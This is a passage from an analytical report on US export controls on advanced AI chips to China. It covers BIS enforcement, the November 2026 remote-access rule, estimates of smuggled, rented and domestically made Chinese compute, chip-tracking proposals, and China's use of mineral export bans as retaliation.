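BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which requires reasonable cause, not a criminal conviction. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides.

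Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). They said that in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singaporean police, and that the Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

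This does show that Commerce was investigating, and investigators sometimes have good reasons not to blacklist a suspect early, since the suspect might destroy evidence or move its chips. But Nvidia's decision was voluntary and didn't bind every reseller, whereas an Entity List restriction would have applied to all of them. If Trump's explanation is right, Commerce knew how to restrict Megaspeed and held back for the sake of relations with Beijing.

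BIS suspended a broader power for similar reasons. Smugglers can evade the Entity List by opening a company under a new name, so in September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, as part of the trade truce with China, it suspended the change for a year. It later extended the suspension to January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

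BIS does punish companies for breaking export rules. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending about $126 million of chipmaking machines to a listed Chinese company through South Korea, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The fine was twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum, but it came about four years after the illegal shipments, which took place in 2021 and 2022. A maximum fine may also be too small to deter a company that doesn't expect to be caught. A seller that makes 50 cents of profit on every dollar of illegal sales still gains on average if its chance of paying the fine is below one in four. Prison sentences and lost customers would make the risk less attractive.

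### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives 19 November as the publication date. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer confirms in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule became binding that day. ETV Bharat, however, reported that it took effect immediately on release.

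Part of the rule is an ordinary export control. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent don't need one if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, under which BIS normally approves licences and some named buyers don't need them.

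The rule also restricts what data centres in any country do with the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, about as much as 750 H100s or H200s. The same limit applies to companies from the other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between data centres that work as one system.

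Suppliers have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the suppliers knew the chips were for a forbidden use. Suppliers also have to watch for intermediaries, such as a Singaporean customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

The rule can also cover chips that are already in place. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets it to mean that an operator that starts renting existing chips to Chinese customers above the limit must get BIS's permission.

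The following examples show how the different parts fit together:

| Example | Does anyone need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports AI chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company imports them for its own data centre in Malaysia, which has no Chinese customers | No, but the supplier must report the shipments |
| The American company later rents 5,000 of those H200s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
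| A large German data centre rents 500 H200s to its only Chinese customer | No |
| The German data centre rents 5,000 H200s to a Chinese shopping site, which uses them only to recommend products | No, if BIS receives a report on the arrangement |

BIS calls the shopping site's program a "commercial recommender system". The exemption also covers programs that choose what to show people on social media, but not systems that generate new content. It spares a lot of ordinary business, but its limits will be hard to enforce. A buyer could use the same chip to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and an exporter in California would have little chance of noticing.

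Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS will consider each application on its merits. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't explained which factors it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days are up.

Another provision now requires chip factories to get a licence to supply certain advanced chips, wherever the chips are going, unless BIS has approved or authorised the company that designed them. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a shell company. It also inconveniences some friendly countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify for authorisation and face immediate disruption unless BIS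 has already approved them.

### Could Washington have acted sooner?

Washington clearly had the authority to refuse licences for the H20 and the H200, but its authority over renting chips is less clear. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. For these reasons, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule.

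BIS now says its October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. That rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS interprets the phrase to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has asked companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the claim because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rentals and many companies thought they were legal.

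If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, then for three years it failed to use a power it had. Even if it is wrong, it could have required a licence to ship physical chips to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023, when it imposed this ordinary export control on shipments to about 40 other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered both countries, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. A lack of authority over cloud services therefore can't explain why so many chips could go there without a licence.

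The change in November 2026 was mainly political. The rule came out a few days after the dispute over Megaspeed became public, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS also added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November, according to PolicyRisk. BIS took both steps without a new law giving it the power to do so.

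It is too early to tell whether the rule will reduce rentals. BIS could make the rule look ineffective by approving most license applications, so any figures will have to separate licensed rentals from other rentals.

### The case for selling

A government may have good reasons not to use all its power. Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales fund American research, keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and help the US government get other concessions from China.

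The argument about research is simplest when Nvidia has unsold chips. A sale to China then brings in money that the company can spend on its next design. If Nvidia can't make enough chips to satisfy everyone, a sale to China may only replace a sale to someone else:

extra revenue = sales to China − sales lost elsewhere

The January 2026 rule is meant to avoid such losses, at least for American customers. Exporters have to show that foundries won't divert capacity from chips for American users (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia planned to fill its first orders from stock, so those sales would have brought in extra revenue. But the government wanted a quarter of it, which would leave Nvidia less to spend on research.

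The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips has received more attention. Trump said that selling the H200 would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, warned senators that restrictions would only help companies such as Huawei. Developers who have written their programs for Nvidia's chips need time and money to switch, so they have less reason to do so while they can still buy those chips. Chinese chipmakers also attracted plenty of capital while the best American chips were unavailable. Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, when it went public in December 2025, and its shares rose by 500 per cent on the first day.

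Moolenaar replies that China can't yet make enough chips to replace American ones. He argued in 2025 that SMIC would produce only about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The estimate assumed that SMIC's output hadn't grown since 2024, so it may have been too low. Still, if Chinese factories can sell everything they make, American chips add to China's supply without taking customers from Huawei. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved were more than four times SMIC's estimated output, and each was much more powerful than a 910B.

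Moolenaar also disputed the evidence that Huawei was catching up. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse if the company had to rely on Chinese factories.

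The two sides are partly talking about different periods. American sales can give China more compute this year and still slow the growth of its chip industry over the next decade. But they will slow it only if Chinese companies can keep buying American chips and Beijing is content to let them. Washington's reversals on the H20 gave Beijing grounds to expect another ban, and a government that expects one has reason to support Huawei whatever Nvidia sells.

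In July 2025, Moolenaar proposed a compromise that would allow only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in volume. This would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers a large gain. But a limit on each chip doesn't limit total computing power, which Moolenaar himself argued in December matters more than the efficiency of one chip. China could buy a million permitted chips, so his proposal would also need a cap on quantity. The January 2026 rule has such a cap, but it is generous, at half of what American customers have received.

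Supporters of restraint can also point out that export controls gave Trump something to offer in trade talks when he wanted minerals, and that provoking Beijing with restrictions could endanger the truce. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), describes a shift towards using export controls more for foreign policy than for national security.

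Democrats in Congress think this goes against the purpose of the law. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it American policy to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They noted that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. If that is true, a better trade deal doesn't remove the danger, though a president might decide that the deal is worth the risk.

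Trade talks haven't always made Washington hold back. BIS released the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping.

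## How much computing power does China get despite the controls?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that in 2026 China had access to computing power equal to about 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to a summary of its study by ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably supplied almost half of it. American companies have several times as much, though the estimates are too rough to give an exact multiple.

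Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100s, while a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20. It also relies on manufacturers' specifications, and few outsiders have tested Chinese chips.

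### Legal purchases and Beijing's refusals

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It puts legal purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Nearly half of this computing power came from about 1.5 million H20s, and a quarter came from H800s. The least certain figure is the number of A100s China bought before October 2022, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide.

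Legal imports have added little since then. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, less than 5 per cent of the number Washington had approved by May.

Beijing's own policy is much of the reason. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025, and it has in effect blocked the H200 to make companies use Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Many H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage got worse. But the policy has exceptions. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received official permission to buy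 American chips in 2026, and that Chinese authorities often ignore black-market imports.

Washington had approved roughly 840,000 chips that China hadn't received, and they would have raised China's total compute by about 18 per cent. Slow American licensing explains some of the shortfall, but because these chips were approved, a low import figure doesn't show that the embargo works.

### How smuggled servers reach China

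A smuggler needs a buyer that Nvidia or a server builder can legally supply. This is typically a little-known company in South-East Asia that orders far more servers than its business could use. The supplier fills the order anyway, and the company passes the servers to brokers, who send them to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

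The largest case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, a sales executive in Taiwan and a contractor. The prosecutors allege, in charges that remain unproven, that the men steered about $2.5 billion of servers containing American technology to a company in South-East Asia, reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that brokers took most of what the company bought there, and that the company had no room to store or use the servers itself. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

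Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of a smaller scheme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, the group allegedly declared that 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips were going to Japan, but 74 of them ended up in China.

Other chips arrive in small lots. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities buying restricted chips as minor items in large equipment contracts. It also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that went through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These sums are far smaller than those in the indictments, partly because C4ADS counted only records that named a restricted chip.

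Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers there have little reason to hide. In 2024 American reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. The United States cannot police this market, so it has to stop the chips before they reach China.

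### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated the number from both the selling and the buying side of the trade.

On the export side, it listed the cases in indictments and news reports, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. Then it scaled up the result to include smuggling that nobody had detected. In simplified form:

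smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged compute reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the estimate is 564,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's median of 530,000 for this method. The estimate rises to 1.4 million if they detect a tenth and falls to 235,000 if they detect 60 per cent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and Epoch chose a quarter as its middle value partly because of research on how much tax evasion and corporate fraud is detected.

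On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an even wider range.

About nine-tenths of the alleged compute comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure depends on an audit in which Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of the company's chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, though it didn't say how many were there. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate would fall by less, because it had already allowed for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China.

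Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk based its cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 on that figure, and Epoch's dealer method also follows CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged how much an average dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

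Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap could represent more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but those reasons would have to explain a very large gap.

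The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure, estimating in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing it by the power one chip draws. If the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling and the rest of each server, the number of chips is considerably lower. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of 2026, which Epoch's doesn't. Even so, SemiAnalysis probably believes smuggling is well above Epoch's median, and it says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

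The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's supply, or some 900,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. It is unclear how many of these Washington could have stopped. A seller could have caught an order large enough to fill a large part of Thailand's data centres by asking where the servers were going. Dent (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. Small dealers who buy a few dozen chips at a time would be much harder to stop.

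### Rented chips in South-East Asia

The Institute for Progress expected rentals to grow faster than China's other sources of compute. It estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, out of China's total of 4.6 million, and would rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rentals would rise from 22 to 32 per cent of the total and supply 43 per cent of the compute China added in 2027. The institute made this projection while it was still urging Washington to restrict rentals, so the projection describes what might have happened without the rule of November 2026.

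ChinaTalk had reached a similar estimate in April, of about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up the probable size of known projects, mostly in South-East Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. Cloud companies don't say how much they rent to Chinese customers, so the multiplier is largely guesswork. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is more cautious and gives only bounds, of 670,000 and 9 million. The upper bound is so high because it includes much of the American cloud capacity that American AI labs aren't known to use.

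In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rentals made up about a fifth of China's compute, down from more than a third in its April estimate. The share fell because the new model included more compute from other sources. The amount of rented compute, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, had not fallen.

These chips are more useful than their share suggests. They sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips, and many are Blackwells, which Chinese companies can't legally import. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could train large models on chips so far away, but a later analysis found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs.

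Epoch AI tracks data centres outside China that probably have Chinese tenants, and almost all of their capacity is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. This concentration makes the route easier to close, because inspectors could check most of China's known rented compute by visiting a few buildings.

For years, Washington let Chinese companies rent AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that BIS could have restricted rentals by attaching conditions to chip export licences, and may have deliberately chosen not to. Renting let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud companies and gave Washington the option of cutting off access later. Carnegie adds that BIS has much less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company there isn't an export.

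Early reports suggest that the November rule is having an effect. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, has allegedly delayed its releases, and data centres in the region have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. These reports cover only a few weeks, and Chinese companies may find other places to rent compute, such as Japan or Kazakhstan. In ChinaTalk's model, each further 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule blocks delays China's supply of training compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would delay it by about half a year.

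### What Chinese companies make

By early 2026 Chinese companies had sold about 2.4 million AI chips of their own, according to ChinaTalk's April count. These had the combined computing power of 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made about half of the chips but supplied more than three-quarters of the computing power, because most of the other companies' chips are much weaker. Alibaba's 470,000 chips, for example, match only about 70,000 H100s.

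Huawei's output is growing from a low base. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 production would match the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American total of 6.89 million. If a B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, as the similar B200 is, Huawei would add some 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents that year.

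The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses much more generous assumptions. Even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their combined computing power would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's output to 2 per cent, because Nvidia is also making more chips and improving them faster.

One reason is that SMIC has no EUV lithography machines. Without them, it has been stuck at what the industry calls 7 nanometres, a technology several years behind TSMC's, and its low yield reduces output further.

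Memory may now be the tighter limit. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese output. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has started to produce HBM3, a generation that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Raising that share to two-fifths would double its supply without any new machines. Chinese production could therefore grow quickly once engineers solve a few problems, and past output is a poor guide to how soon they will.

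If Moolenaar is right that Huawei got Taiwanese and Korean parts through shell companies, some of the chips counted as Chinese were partly made elsewhere. His claim is consistent with the production figures. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million Ascend chips from Huawei since early 2024, but Moolenaar put SMIC's output at only about 200,000 a year. If both figures are right, SMIC could have made at most about a third of those chips, and the rest contain processors from abroad. But SMIC may also have made more than Moolenaar estimated.

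A processor that Huawei obtained from TSMC through a front company is a leak in American export controls, just like a smuggled H100, so it is little evidence of what Chinese factories can do. China may get fewer foreign parts in future. Since the November rule tightened the checks on chip factories' customers, TSMC and Samsung have reportedly begun to pause shipments to companies including ByteDance and Baidu.

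Chinese companies don't use all the chips they have. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that weaker chips sit idle while the country is short of advanced ones, because software runs poorly on the weaker chips and nobody matches spare capacity with users. Large Chinese sites also have less compute than their American counterparts. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

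### China's total compared with America's

Only ChinaTalk's April figures give a range for every route. The last column shows whether Washington was unable to stop each route or chose not to.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Could Washington have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes, except for chips sold before the controls began |
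| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Partly, with more inspectors and better checks on buyers |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Partly, with allied help on machines and memory |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Mostly, but it left this route open until November 2026 |
| China in total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |
| Large American cloud companies | About 16 million | None given | |

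The low end of the total's range is the sum of the four low figures, and the high end is the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low, so the true 90 per cent range is probably narrower. A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring because the two authors hadn't compared their numbers, though the second method involves even more guessing.

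Slightly more than half of China's compute in this table came from legal purchases and rentals. The United States could have prevented nearly all of the purchases and probably most of the rentals. People who attribute leaks in the embargo to a lack of will are therefore right about the larger share of this compute, but their argument is weaker for Chinese-made chips and small-scale smuggling.

By the time of the later estimates, China's total had grown to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents according to the Institute for Progress, or about 6 million if the 1.2 million rented ones really were a fifth of the total. Official figures put China's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). This equals about 2.6 million H100s if officials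 counted 16-bit operations, or about 1.3 million if they counted 8-bit ones. Both numbers are below the 3.6 million implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate for chips inside China, perhaps because companies don't report smuggled chips to the government.

In the table, American cloud companies have almost six times as much compute as China. They rent some of it to Chinese customers, so the two rows overlap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at 16 to 1. ServerNews says this ratio is for training compute, which may partly explain the difference.

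China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. With a sixteenth of the compute, China would be two years behind if the six-month doubling rate were all that mattered. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the difference to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing denies American accusations that Chinese developers do this maliciously. Whatever the reason, an embargo can keep a rival far behind in compute without keeping its models equally far behind.

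### Tracking chips after the sale

BIS's staff of fewer than 600 already takes much longer to process licence applications than it did a few years ago. The November rule gives it about a hundred more applications a year and data centres around the world to check. Hiring inspectors would help, but an inspector can visit a site only occasionally, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to prepare for inspections.

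A chip that reports its own location would make inspectors less necessary. One method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server, so it can't be in China. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The chip also needs a secret key to prove its identity. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond in its place.

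The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way of knowing where exported AI chips are. The original draft accepts inspections, sworn statements from companies or location signals. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

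In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has also questioned whether smuggling is big enough to matter, describing known diversion in October as insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" compared with the compute China already has. That position is hard to reconcile with the estimates above unless almost no smuggling goes undetected.

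The claim that chip tracking may not be feasible has also weakened. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are.

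The act wasn't yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to put it in the final version of the annual defence bill. The same package contains the MATCH Act, whose ban on servicing machines was softened to a licence requirement, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both houses still had to pass the package.

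The act would instruct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If it chooses inventory monitoring and sellers can comply with occasional stock checks, smugglers can use the same methods as before. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government when they suspected diversion.

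Tracking also has limits that better technology won't remove. It shows where a chip is, but doesn't switch it off. Foster wants a further law requiring advanced chips to verify their licence before they can run. Tracking also doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Johor, because that chip is where it is supposed to be. The American analyst who expects tracking to make smuggling negligible may be right about future sales, but many of the chips already in China will be useful for years, so China's total computing power would take time to reflect the change.

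### Have the controls backfired?

Critics of the embargo argue that it speeds up the growth of the Chinese chip industry. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Removing the leading supplier gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese production has sped up alongside the controls. It adds that the chip shortage probably led Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then published.

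Huawei seems to be moving faster. It has brought forward its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by nine months to early 2027. The Institute for Progress had expected Huawei to match the H200 no earlier than the end of that year.

But faster Chinese production isn't enough to show that the embargo backfired. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about AI and the compute it needs, not about chips for their own sake. By that standard, they backfire only if

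extra Chinese chips made because of the controls > foreign compute lost because of the controls

H20 sales give a rough idea of how much computing power China lost to the controls. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on about 1.5 million H20s and got 224,000 H100-equivalents. The same money would have bought 600,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a loss of about 376,000 H100-equivalents. The controls would have made up for that loss only if they were responsible for more than two-fifths of all the AI chips that Chinese companies had sold by early 2026. That isn't impossible, but the estimate of the loss leaves out the extra chips China might have bought without limits and the extra money it spent on smuggled ones, which can cost one and a half to two times the normal price. The estimate also doesn't count the H20's fast memory, so it overstates the loss for companies that mainly wanted to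 run models.

The gap is wider for 2026. The 3.4 million H200s and similar chips that companies applied to send China were at least eight times Huawei's estimated production for the year. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, but even the quarter that BIS approved would have provided more than twice as much compute as the most Huawei was likely to make. Even if the controls had been responsible for every chip Huawei made that year, China would have had more compute with unrestricted imports.

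China might not have accepted those imports, however. It set up a state investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the embargo, and Huawei had needed a replacement for TSMC since 2020, so some of the growth in Chinese production would probably have happened without the embargo. When Washington allowed the H20 and later the H200, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Critics can reply that Beijing did so because it had learned from earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting the controls now wouldn't undo the damage. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has good evidence for how much each contributed.

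For now, Chinese factories can't meet existing demand, so another ban on Nvidia's products would do little to raise their output. The risk that a ban backfires will grow if SMIC and CXMT solve their production problems, because extra demand would then lead them to make more chips.

Official Chinese forecasts don't suggest that this will close the gap soon. They put the country's AI compute at nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030, or growth of less than 40 per cent a year from the September 2026 level. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. China could easily beat its forecast, given the past year's 146 per cent growth, but some of that growth came from American chips.

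## How does the threat of retaliation limit an embargo?

The threat of retaliation can make a government less willing to impose an embargo without making it less capable of doing so. If China can harm the United States enough in response to new chip controls, Washington will impose fewer of them, even though it has the same legal powers and the same hold on the supply chain as before. China can therefore weaken the American embargo without smuggling in or making any more chips.

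A threat can work before anyone carries it out, because a government has to consider how much each new control adds to the danger:

expected cost of retaliation = rise in the chance of retaliation × damage it would do

Suppose that losing Chinese minerals would cost the United States $50 billion, and that a new chip control would raise the chance of losing them from 10 to 30 per cent. The control would then add $10 billion in expected costs, so it wouldn't be worth imposing if its benefit to the United States were $8 billion. If stockpiles halved the damage, the added expected cost would fall to $5 billion and the control would be worth imposing.

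### Gallium and germanium, 2023–2024

In 2023, China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some chips, satellites and military equipment. In December 2024, it banned shipments of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its reviews of graphite exports. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), observers widely saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls.

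China had a strong position, at least in gallium. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites an official American estimate that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. But the ban didn't make Washington retreat, and a month later Biden published the AI Diffusion Rule, which went much further than the controls China was protesting. The ban applied only to shipments to the United States, so chip factories in Taiwan could still buy the materials and traders elsewhere could try to resell them to Americans. Biden also had only a few weeks left in office and little reason to worry about a long dispute.

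### Rare earths and the H20, 2025

China had more success the next year. In April 2025, China imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements after President Trump announced tariffs on goods from around the world. Carmakers, robot makers and arms manufacturers need these elements, largely for magnets. The two governments reached a first agreement in Geneva in May, but China was slow to issue export licences, and American manufacturers began shutting down operations for lack of material. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* interprets the slow licensing as a way to bring the United States back to negotiations. Slow licensing allowed China to apply pressure without formally leaving the agreement.

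Washington had meanwhile suspended some sales to China of components for jet engines and semiconductors (Fortune, 2025). On 11 June, after about two months of severe shortages, negotiators in London agreed on a way to restart rare earth exports. The United States said it would lift certain export controls in return (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

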